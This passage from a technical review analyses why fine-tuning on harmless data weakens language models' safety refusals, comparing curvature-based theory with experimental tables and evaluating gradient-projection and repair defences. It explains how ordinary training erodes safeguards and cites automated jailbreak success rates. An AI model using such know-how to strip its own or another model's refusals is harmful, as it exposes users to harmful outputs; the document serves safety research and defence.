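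A real model is rarely at an exact optimum, and even a slight slope can outweigh a quartic term early in training. If S in the two-weight case also had a slope of 0.01 along b, that slope would add 0.001 to the harm at t = 0.1, about three times the quartic contribution. A first-order check would detect the slope's contribution. The theorem also covers only gradient flow over a short period of unspecified length. Developers train with finite steps and usually with optimisers that rescale the gradient.

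### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets. They trained each model both in full and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each model then responded to 520 harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores.

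| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
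| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, every dataset made both models more harmful. Training on a hundred school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to its scores after training on bad advice. LLaMA's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, but Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

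Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the LLaMA runs with LoRA on SamSum and GSM8K each scored 1.10, slightly below the untouched model's 1.11. These two runs are evidence against applying the theorem to fine-tuning in general, but they don't contradict it, because nobody checked whether its conditions held in them.

The experiments tested an Overlap Score rather than the quartic law. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues compressed the finished update to 4,096 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. They estimated F in the same compressed space from 100 safe answers. The score is wᵀFw, where w is the compressed update, and equals twice the curvature term in the expansion of the safety loss. They call the score first-order, apparently because it leaves out the curvature of the training loss, but it is quadratic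 in the update.

Under full fine-tuning, the score was high for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one, and lower for the three ordinary ones. It failed on the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching, which scored like ordinary data even though training on them gave harmfulness of 3.68 and 3.70, about the same as training on deliberately wrong medical advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this. The failure is awkward for a developer because these were the examples that looked harmless but were not. Gradient matching by He and colleagues had identified them before any training on them, though for a different model.

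Some of the score's success may come from the length of the update rather than its direction. The score is not divided by the squared length, so a dataset that moves the weights further gets a higher score even if the direction is less sensitive. Compression adds to the problem because two unrelated unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/64 in size, so a long update gets a positive score even when it has no real overlap.

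With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues attribute this either to new dominant directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices or to stronger curvature coupling. They didn't test either explanation.

The paper also presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It can do this only after the fine-tuning is finished, because it uses the actual weight change. By then, a developer could test the model directly on the 520 requests.

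Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ, the number that could serve as a warning before training. They recommend that practitioners estimate it, but describe second-order analysis as computationally prohibitive. Computing the full Hessian is prohibitive, but Kh is a single Hessian-vector product, which can be approximated without second derivatives by taking the difference between two training gradients a small step apart. Weighting that product by F then takes about a hundred inner products, one for each safe answer used to estimate F. The result would still be an estimate at one point, but it could be compared with what happened in training.

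They also did not measure how harm grew with training time t. If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, the KL divergence from the starting model should at first grow as t². If the overlap comes only from curvature, the divergence should at first grow as t⁴. Doubling the length of a short run would multiply the divergence by about 4 in the first case and about 16 in the second. Without this measurement, the results in the table fit either explanation.

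In February 2026, Springer and colleagues wrote that curvature "systematically steers" training into sensitive regions and that first-order methods cannot detect or defend the structure responsible. A June abstract by four of the eight authors makes narrower claims. It is listed as Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, but that title describes work on adversarial attacks and probably belongs to a different paper. Turbal and colleagues claim only that curvature can cause such drift and that static first-order protection can fail under certain conditions. They limit the quartic result to the onset of degradation under gradient flow, and they call the Fisher matrix a proxy for the degree of harm. They still describe the three conditions as sufficient to guarantee degradation. If the definitions have not changed, the cancelling example above contradicts the quartic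 rate but not the weaker claim that some degradation is guaranteed, since a little harm remains.

### How few directions matter

The first condition has some experimental support. Springer and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of F fell steeply after the first few in both of their models. Part of this drop is guaranteed, because a matrix estimated from 100 answers, with one gradient each, has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The steep fall within those 100 is more informative, but it needs to be compared with the same measurement for something other than safety.

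Guo, Chen and colleagues made that comparison in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), using a chat model with 8 billion weights, 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. For each set, they examined the 64 largest eigenvalues in every block of weights. The largest accounted for 49.1% of the total for safety and 27.1% for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, at 71.8% against 22.3%. But the estimated number of important directions was 8 for safety and 11 for science, so low rank is hardly unique to safety.

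"Low rank" can also describe a large set of directions. Springer and colleagues prove that if the activations and error signals for safety occupy r dimensions, the Fisher matrix for a k × k weight matrix has rank at most rk. With k = 4,096 and r = 10, that limit is 40,960 directions out of about 16.8 million. This is only 0.24% of them, but would still be a lot to track during training.

Even if few directions matter for safety, other tasks may use the same ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) searched for a subspace that contains the updates relevant to safety and that unrelated training does not affect. The main directions of harmful and helpful fine-tuning overlapped strongly, while alignment updates and harmful updates shared no consistent set of directions that could serve as a safety subspace. The paper concludes that the shared directions support learning in general.

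This is compatible with a low-rank Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive the model is rather than where updates go. But it makes the second condition less plausible. If ordinary training uses the directions on which refusals depend, the first gradient may already overlap with them, in which case curvature isn't needed to explain the damage. Awasthi and colleagues derive their lower bound on side effects from that kind of initial overlap. Defences that project gradients away from sensitive directions would also remove some of what the task needs.

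### Flatter after alignment, sharper after fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues argue that safety is fragile because a few directions around the aligned model are sharply curved. Guo and colleagues' measurements of how that curvature changes complicate this explanation. After they gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, the largest safety eigenvalue fell by a factor of about 100 across most layers. When they then fine-tuned this model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the eigenvalue kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block. The corresponding rise for science questions was 1.2-fold.

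They conclude that alignment routes harmful requests to refusals through a narrow path near the output, and that harmless fine-tuning makes this path sharp and easy to disrupt. But they measured the sharpness after fine-tuning had already broken the refusals. An update's damage depends on the curvature between the old weights and the new ones, so a rise in curvature at the new weights could be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

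The measure is also a problem because Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher matrix, which takes gradients for fixed target responses, whereas the true Fisher matrix averages over responses the model itself would produce. They also took their safety requests from the set used for the extra safety training. Suppose a single number inside the model controls whether it refuses, and the probability of refusal is p. The empirical Fisher value for a refusal target is (1−p)², and the true value is p(1−p). When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical value falls by a factor of 100 and the true value by a factor of only about 9. A hundredfold flattening could therefore reflect little more than the model learning its refusals well, and the later sharpening little more than the model partly losing them.

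The science comparison doesn't rule out that the measure mostly tracks how well the model fits its targets. Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples reduced accuracy on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than it reduced refusals, so a measure of fit would also rise less for science.

Whatever its cause, the flat starting point makes a curvature check before training unreliable. The check would have found the model with extra safety training much less sensitive than the original, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised that model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%.

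The table below shows this rate for two model families, averaged over two runs. Guo and colleagues started from the original chat models and from versions with extra safety training, and fine-tuned each on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
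| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning took 25 steps on 100 examples and 1,250 steps on 5,000, but the longer runs were not consistently worse. Most of the damage seems to happen very early, which fits a steep onset. But these runs can't show whether the harm grew as t² or t⁴, because the rate had already levelled off after 25 steps.

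The updates also reduced the models' general ability. The original Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better, since its score fell from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples. If 25 steps reduce a model's general knowledge this much, the steps may be too large for any local approximation, first-order or second-order, to be accurate.

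LoRA caused much less damage. After 100 examples, both original models complied with fewer harmful requests than before, although with only two runs the decrease could be chance. Harmless fine-tuning therefore need not weaken refusals, as the LLaMA runs of Springer and colleagues also show. But after 5,000 examples the original Llama model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, so a model that passes a safety test after a short run may still fail after a longer one. Either a slow turn caused by curvature or the accumulation of many small first-order effects could produce this delay.

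Guo and colleagues also tested whether conflicting gradients are necessary for the damage. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers, then trained the original Llama model on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the rate was 66.7%. For the model with 10,000 safety examples, low-conflict data chosen by the second method led to a higher attack success rate than random data did (70.6% against 63.4%).

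They conclude that general drift is enough to break refusals. The results show that a low rank in such a screen gives little assurance, but a first-order effect may still have been present, because the lowest-ranked examples can still have harmful gradients. The first ranking also used only harmful answers as references, and He and colleagues had found that this version of gradient matching can misorder examples. Testing the drift explanation would require data whose first-order effect on the safety loss is close to zero, not just lower than that of other data.

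*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes the loss of refusals as one case of a wider pattern, in which harmless training partly undoes what a model learned earlier. Such training can also restore capabilities that developers had removed. On this view, the direction of the damage depends on the model's training history as well as on the new data.

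Much of the effect of safety training seems to survive harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and fifty did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, without changing the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also presents evidence that safety behaviour shifts to less influential parts of the weight space instead of disappearing. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content.

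Guo and colleagues traced the change inside the model by measuring how strongly each layer's activations favoured words of refusal or compliance. In the fine-tuned model the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, whichever layer caused the change. The surviving refusal signal matters more for checking updates, because a check that looked for it in the middle of the network would find it in a model that no longer refuses.

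## Removing the safety-relevant part of each gradient

If fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving the weights in a few sensitive directions, a developer could remove the part of each gradient that lies along those directions and keep the rest. Researchers call this gradient projection. Because it acts during training, it can respond to directions that become sensitive only after the weights have moved, which filtering the data beforehand can't do.

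Zhang and colleagues, who measured how mathematics and database code weakened Llama-3.1's refusals, built a defence of this kind called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). Each training step has five parts:

1. Compute the task gradient from a batch of 64 training examples.
2. Compute a safety gradient from one fixed example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the model refuses.
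3. Take the inner product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, use the task gradient unchanged, because to first order the step won't make the refusal less likely.
4. If it is negative, find the k strongest directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix and subtract the task gradient's component along them.
5. Update the weights with what is left, then start again from the new weights.

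The subtraction in part 4 replaces the task gradient G of a weight matrix with G − UUᵀG, where the columns of U are the k leading left singular vectors of the safety gradient. These directions account for most of the safety gradient's size.

Example A from the discussion of data screening has a task gradient of (−3, −4) and a safety gradient of (2, 1). Their inner product is −10, so they conflict. Removing the task gradient's component along (2, 1) leaves (1, −2), whose inner product with (2, 1) is zero. To first order, a step on A that would have raised the safety loss by 0.10 now leaves it unchanged.

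### How concentrated safety gradients are

SPF relies on a small number of directions, k, capturing most of the safety gradient. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the ten strongest directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. The safety figures for Mistral and Qwen were 88% and 90%, while no task gradient in those models exceeded 48%.

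Part of this difference may come from text length. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one new direction, so a short exchange can't produce a gradient with many directions. Refusals are usually shorter than worked mathematics solutions. Comparing texts of equal length would show how much of the concentration is specific to safety.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the main directions from a single safety example overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch in Llama. This makes it practical for SPF to re-estimate them at every step. In one comparison, SPF took 1.61 GPU hours and ordinary fine-tuning took 1.26.

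### Results

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after five epochs. In each pair, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second for SPF.

| Model | Before training | Harmful answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% / 1.9% | 7.6% / 0% | 28.5% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% / 24.0% | 29.4% / 1.8% | 34.5% / 4.2% |
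| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% / 12.4% | 14.5% / 0.3% | 27.0% / 1.5% |

(For Qwen after ordinary training on code, Zhang and colleagues give 27.0% in two places and 21.8% in a third.)

SPF reduced task performance only slightly. Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The protection also lasted through longer training, whereas with the strongest rival defence, Llama's attack success rate on the harmful data rose from 4.6% after five epochs to 26.4% after twenty. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method of finding prompts that defeat refusals, still succeeded 12.9% of the time against the Llama model trained on code and 33.6% of the time against the Mistral one.

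Training on mathematics and code with SPF made all three models safer than they were at the start. To first order, projection alone would only hold the safety loss steady. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to steps that already favour refusal, which SPF leaves unchanged. A model that refuses too readily would also score well on the safety measure. The accuracy figures rule out a model that refuses everything, but they don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous.

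### The bound on total drift

The proof behind SPF assumes plain gradient descent and a projection that removes the safety gradient completely. Let η be the learning rate and pₜ the projected task gradient at step t. The update is −ηpₜ, and its inner product with the safety gradient is zero, so the first-order change in the safety loss S is zero at every step. Only the quadratic part of the general error bound is left:

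S(θₜ₊₁) − S(θₜ) ≤ (Lη²/2)‖pₜ‖².

As before, L limits how fast the gradient of S can change as the weights move. Adding up all T steps gives

S(θ_T) − S(θ₀) ≤ (Lη²/2)(‖p₀‖² + … + ‖p_T₋₁‖²).

If a developer halves the learning rate and takes twice as many steps, this bound falls by about half. With small enough steps it can be as close to zero as the developer likes.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrite the bound in terms of the drop in task loss, but that version understates the effect of batch noise. It depends on a lemma which implies that an average noisy step from a minimum of the task loss would lower the loss further, which is impossible. Repairing the lemma adds a term of (Lη²/2)Tσ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradients. The sum above still holds because it doesn't use the lemma.

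Their training run took about 585 steps (five epochs on 7,473 mathematics problems, in batches of 64) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If S is the negative log-probability of a refusal, a rise of 0.1 in S makes the refusal about 10% less likely, and a rise of 0.69 halves its probability. The table gives the largest drift the bound allows if the projected gradient keeps the same length throughout.

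| L | Gradient length 1 | Gradient length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 12 |

The bound is useful in the top row and worthless in the bottom right corner. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate L, so their results can't show which row applies.

The experiments also used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. AdamW can move every weight by about the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. If all 8 billion weights move by 2 × 10⁻⁵, the step has a length of about 1.8, and over 585 steps the quadratic term alone allows a drift of about 940L. Even if the weights move a tenth as far, it allows 9.4L. L would have to be about 0.01 to keep that below 0.1, which isn't plausible for a model whose refusals break so easily.

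AdamW can also bring back the first-order term. In the example above, the projected gradient was (1, −2). If the optimiser halves the movement of the first weight, the step follows (0.5, −2), whose inner product with the safety gradient (2, 1) is −1, so the safety loss rises again.

The projection is also incomplete. If ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, the remainder is still 39% as long as the full gradient, and the task gradient can conflict with it. Subtracting the component along the whole safety gradient, as in the two-weight example, would make the first-order change exactly zero for the one refusal that supplied the gradient. SPF's wider subtraction may protect other refusals better, but the proof doesn't cover it.

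Whether protecting one refusal extends to all harmful requests has to be tested empirically. Zhang and colleagues found that using a single general request worked about as well as averaging over 64 varied ones. Using requests about one category of harm didn't always protect against the others.

### How often to re-estimate the directions

Recomputing the safety gradient at every step takes time, so a developer might do it every K steps instead. If no projected gradient is longer than G, then by the jth step after an estimate the weights have moved at most jηG, and the safety gradient may have changed by up to LjηG. The next step can therefore have a first-order effect of up to Ljη²G². Adding these effects to the quadratic terms multiplies the whole bound by K. With L = 10,000 and G = 1, the bound for the run above is 0.001 if the developer recomputes the safety gradient at every step, 0.035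 if every 30 steps, and 0.68 if never, which is enough to halve the probability of a refusal.

Other methods differ in what they protect and how often they update the projection. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GuardSpace, which keeps a model's responses to harmful prompts fixed during fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) introduces WSR-Tune, which protects safety by freezing part of the model in a new coordinate system.

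Two other methods address the opposite problem, in which safety training damages general ability. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA) in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

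| Method | Protects | Source of the directions | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Safety | Gradient of one refusal | Every step |
| GuardSpace | Safety | Activations on 520 harmful prompts | Never |
| WSR-Tune | Safety | Activations and gradients on refusals | Never |
| NSPO | General ability | Activations on 1,000 general examples | Never |
| OGPSA | General ability | Gradients on helpful and truthful answers | Every 5 or 30 steps |

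Sun and colleagues tested the effect of re-estimating the directions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B safety training with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 3.3% before training and 1.6% after ordinary safety training. With OGPSA, it scored 3.5% when they updated the directions every two steps, 2.9% when they updated them every ten, and 1.5% when they never did, so the fixed projection gave no protection on this test. On the MMLU knowledge test, however, the fixed projection did best, with 74.9% against 72.4% for updates every two steps.

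GuardSpace can keep its projection fixed for a different reason. It records the activations that enter each layer when the model reads harmful prompts, and finds the directions in which those activations have no component, known as their null space. A projector P inside the layer restricts LoRA's added matrices to this null space. If x is a recorded activation, then Px = 0, so the added matrices have no effect on x however large they grow. If this holds in every layer, each layer receives the same input as before, and the network's output after each of these prompts doesn't change. This argument needs neither a linear approximation nor L. It also works with any optimiser, because the projector is part of the layer. NSPO projects the gradient instead, so an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately could undo its protection.

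The exact guarantee covers only the activations recorded from the prompts, so it applies to the first token of a reply but not to later tokens. It also requires a null space to exist. If 520 prompts have eight tokens each, they produce 4,160 activations, enough to fill every direction in a layer 4,096 numbers wide and leave no null space. In practice, a developer has to count directions in which the activations are small as part of the null space, which makes the guarantee approximate. Niu and colleagues note that exact zeros are rare and treat any eigenvalue below 5 × 10⁻⁴ as zero.

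Even so, GuardSpace worked well in tests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics mixed with 10% harmful examples. The share of unsafe answers was 56.0% with ordinary LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace, but 52.0% when they removed the projector. With the projector, the attack success rate stayed near its lowest level for all eight epochs tested. A projector built from 120 prompts let the share of unsafe answers reach 24.8%, while one built from more than 220 kept it at about 4% to 6%.

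### Does curvature defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues argued that first-order methods cannot defend against drift caused by curvature. Their argument is strong against methods that compute the gradient once, before training, but much weaker against methods that recompute it at every step, as the earlier two-weight example shows. In that example, the training loss is −b + 0.5ab, the safety loss is 50a², and both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss to about 3.2 after 100 steps.

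Adding projection doesn't change the first two steps, because the safety gradient is still zero. The second step moves a to −0.00005, which makes the safety gradient nonzero. From then on the projection removes any movement along a, and the safety loss stays at about 0.0000001. The bound allows a drift of 0.5 here, so it holds but is very loose. Projecting with only the gradient from the starting point would have given no protection.

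Protecting a fixed direction can leave a model less safe than ordinary training would. Suppose the safety loss is 50(a + 0.25b²)², the version in which the sensitive direction turns. At the start, the sharply curved direction is a. If a defence holds a at zero while b rises to 1, the final safety loss is 3.125, compared with about 0.013 under ordinary training. Repeated projection with small enough steps avoids this because it follows the direction as it turns.

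Turbal and colleagues' narrower claim, that static first-order protection can fail under certain conditions, therefore holds up better than their original claim. Projecting at every step stops first-order drift in the chosen directions. Drift can still come from errors in estimating those directions, from changes in them between estimates, and from the quadratic term. Filtering the data once has the same weakness as projecting once, which may partly explain why Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples still broke refusals.

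SPF's results don't show how much of the damage in real models comes from curvature. Zhang and colleagues found that harmless task gradients often opposed the safety gradient during training, so there was plenty of first-order conflict to remove. Running SPF on the same harmless data with different intervals between estimates of the safety directions would help separate the two causes. If fixed directions worked as well as fresh ones, curvature would probably be a minor factor.

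### When safety and usefulness share directions

Projection does not hinder the learning of other abilities if safety and those abilities use different directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found no subspace that separated them. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence of substantial overlap in weights and activations.

SPF's small loss of accuracy is compatible with this finding. SPF can work without a separate safety subspace, as long as the task can make progress in enough other directions. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows, removing ten directions eliminates about 0.24% of the possible movement. When Zhang and colleagues removed 100 or 1,000 directions, math accuracy fell noticeably. A legitimate task that depended on the same ten directions as refusal would suffer even if only those ten were removed, for the same reason that SPF prevents a model from learning harmful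 answers.

The methods that protect general ability have the same trade-off. Niu and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.8% to 0.5% while its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%. But when they built the projector from 2,000 general examples instead of 500, general ability improved and safety declined. More examples leave a smaller null space, and so less room for safety training.

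OGPSA also recovered only part of the performance lost in safety training. After two stages of safety training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 67.3% to 43.3%. With OGPSA it was 57.7%, a recovery of 60% of the loss. The remaining damage could come from shared directions, second-order effects, or skills that the reference data didn't represent. Sun and colleagues describe their result as a local, first-order statement about the chosen reference losses.

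WSR-Tune is designed to reduce the overlap by rewriting each weight matrix in terms of the main directions of the activations on harmful prompts and refusals. It then freezes the entries to which the safety loss is most sensitive. Kim and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Freezing the most sensitive 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing the most sensitive half reduced it to 18.4%. In the new coordinates, freezing 10% of the entries reduced it to 14.7%. Safety information that looks scattered among individual weights can thus be more compact in other coordinates, although a direction that both safety and a task depend on will still be shared.

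### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model can no longer project the gradients of that run, but can try to repair the model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes an update that raises the loss on harmful material while limiting the increase in loss on material the model should retain. The update is H⁻¹f, where f is the gradient of the loss on harmful material and H is the Hessian of the loss on retained material. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the loss on retained material curves sharply and lengthens it in directions where that loss is flat.

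Suppose H has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two weights, and f is (1, 1). The update is then (0.01, 1). If the retained loss has zero gradient at the starting weights, then to second order this update raises the harmful loss by 1.01 and the retained loss by 0.505. A step along f that raised the harmful loss by the same amount would raise the retained loss by 12.9.

The method keeps the Hessian manageable by working only on the added LoRA matrices and approximating its inverse from recent gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the share of harmful answers to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best of three rival defences. The share was 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to the 382 test prompts.

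The evidence that fine-tuning leaves the safety structure in place is less convincing than these results. For Llama-3-8B, losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995. A correlation doesn't change when every loss shifts by the same amount, so it would stay high even if fine-tuning made all harmful answers more likely by the same factor. The average loss on harmful material did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09.

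Using curvature does not certify that the repaired model is safe. The Hessian in the formula describes damage to the retained abilities, not the safety of the updated model. The practical version also drops the explicit limit on update size and relies on scaling the step instead. The developer still has to test whether the repaired model refuses.

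## Forecasting what a model will forget

A model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning has forgotten something it learned earlier. Fine-tuning can also erase other skills. Researchers usually study forgetting by training a model on one task, then on another, and measuring how much the loss on the old task rises. Several groups have checked first- and second-order forecasts against this measured increase.

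### When the slope disappears

Let S now be the loss on the old task, with gradient g and Hessian H at the weights where training on that task ended. If training reached a minimum of S, g is zero, so the linear term gᵀΔ is zero whatever the new task is. Any forgetting must then come from ½ΔᵀHΔ or higher-order terms.

Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. In *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, Shu, Mu and Dai (2026) allow the leftover gradient a length of up to ε, so the linear term for an update Δ is at most ε‖Δ‖. Suppose the update has length 0.2 and the curvature along it is 1, which gives a curvature term of 0.02. If ε is 0.01, the linear term is at most 0.002, a tenth of the curvature term. If the model has only half learned the old task and ε is 1, the linear term can be as large as 0.2. The linear term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the curvature term, the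 new training improves the old skill.

When a model reaches the minimum of its average training loss, the gradient of that average is zero, but the loss on held-out examples can still have a nonzero gradient. So can the loss on an individual training example, because the training gradients only need to average to zero.

### Updates fall on the sharpest directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compared first-order and second-order forecasts with measured forgetting. They trained image classifiers on ten classes of pictures and then on ten others. In a harder case, the second task was to judge the sentiment of text. The first-order forecast captured little of the rise in loss on the first task, and sometimes predicted an improvement. The second-order forecast captured more of the rise, especially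 early in training on the second task, but not all of it.

Random changes to the weights caused almost no forgetting because they barely moved the weights in the directions where the old loss curved most sharply. Those were 0.06% of all directions, so a random update would put about 0.06% of its squared length there. The new task's update put nearly 10% there.

Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 100 in six directions and 0.01 in the rest. The average curvature is about 0.07, which determines the average harm from a random update. If an update has a tenth of its squared length in the six sharp directions, the curvature along it is about 10, so it does about 143 times as much harm as a random update of the same length.

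Peng and colleagues express this as

forgetting ≈ ½ α ‖Δ‖² (tr H / n),

where n is the number of weights and tr H / n is the average curvature. The factor α is 1 for a random update. In the experiments, α was on the order of 1,000. Adding random noise to a model's weights can therefore make it look far more robust than it will be in training.

Peng and colleagues attribute this alignment to the old task's weight matrices, which after training amplify a few directions and nearly erase the others. To compute a layer's gradient, the network passes inputs forward through the earlier layers and errors backward through the later ones. The curvature of the old loss in that layer depends on the same two passes, so the new task's gradient and the directions in which the old loss curves most sharply lie in the same small subspace. This explains how training a model on a text task can damage its performance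 on an image task.

The proof covers only the first step of new training in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. It also assumes that the new task's data is random relative to the old task's. The effect disappears in a network with one layer, because there are no other layers for the signals to pass through.

The same analysis reveals a gap in gradient projection methods that use activations alone to choose which directions to protect, since activations reflect only the forward pass. Peng and colleagues added a matching projection for the backward pass. On a set of images split into ten tasks, this reduced one method's average accuracy loss on earlier tasks from 8.4 percentage points to 1.4. GuardSpace and NSPO also build their projectors from activations, so a similar addition might help them.

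Shu and colleagues analyse the opposite approach, zeroth-order training, which makes the update more random by estimating the gradient from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. They prove that, to second order, such an update causes less forgetting on average than a gradient step of the same average squared length exactly when the curvature along the gradient step is above average. In the example with 10,000 weights, using one random direction per step would reduce the average curvature along the step from 10 to about 0.07. But it would also reduce the average movement along the gradient to 1% of its former length, so the model would learn the new task much more slowly.

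### How well the quadratic forecast fits

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the curvature term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, over whole fine-tuning runs. They pretrained language models with 60 million weights on 12 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code. For each run they computed the term from the actual weight change Δ and compared it with the measured rise in the pretraining loss. They left out the linear term because long pretraining makes the gradient small.

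The forecast was usually too high. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small and became less accurate as that rate grew. It was also less accurate after longer pretraining. It was more accurate for models pretrained with higher learning rates or with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at weights shifted to increase the loss and so favours regions where the loss is flatter.

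A forecast based on the starting curvature is too high if the curvature falls on the way to the new weights. For a single weight x, the losses log cosh x and cosh x − 1 both have zero slope and a curvature of 1 at x = 0, so the quadratic forecast for both is ½x².

| Change in x | Forecast | Actual rise, log cosh x | Actual rise, cosh x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 |

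The language models mostly behaved like the first loss. This is plausible because the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, grows at most roughly in proportion to the network's token scores once those scores are badly wrong, while a quadratic keeps getting steeper. Larger updates would then worsen the overestimate, as Watts and colleagues found when they raised the fine-tuning learning rate.

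An upper bound found by experiment cannot certify the next update, which may behave like the second loss. The two losses have the same slope and curvature at the starting point, so no second-order measurement there can rule this out. A certificate would need a limit on how much the curvature can increase between the old weights and the new ones. Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature guarantees nothing outside the region where the loss is close to quadratic. Like the Overlap Score, their forecast requires the finished update.

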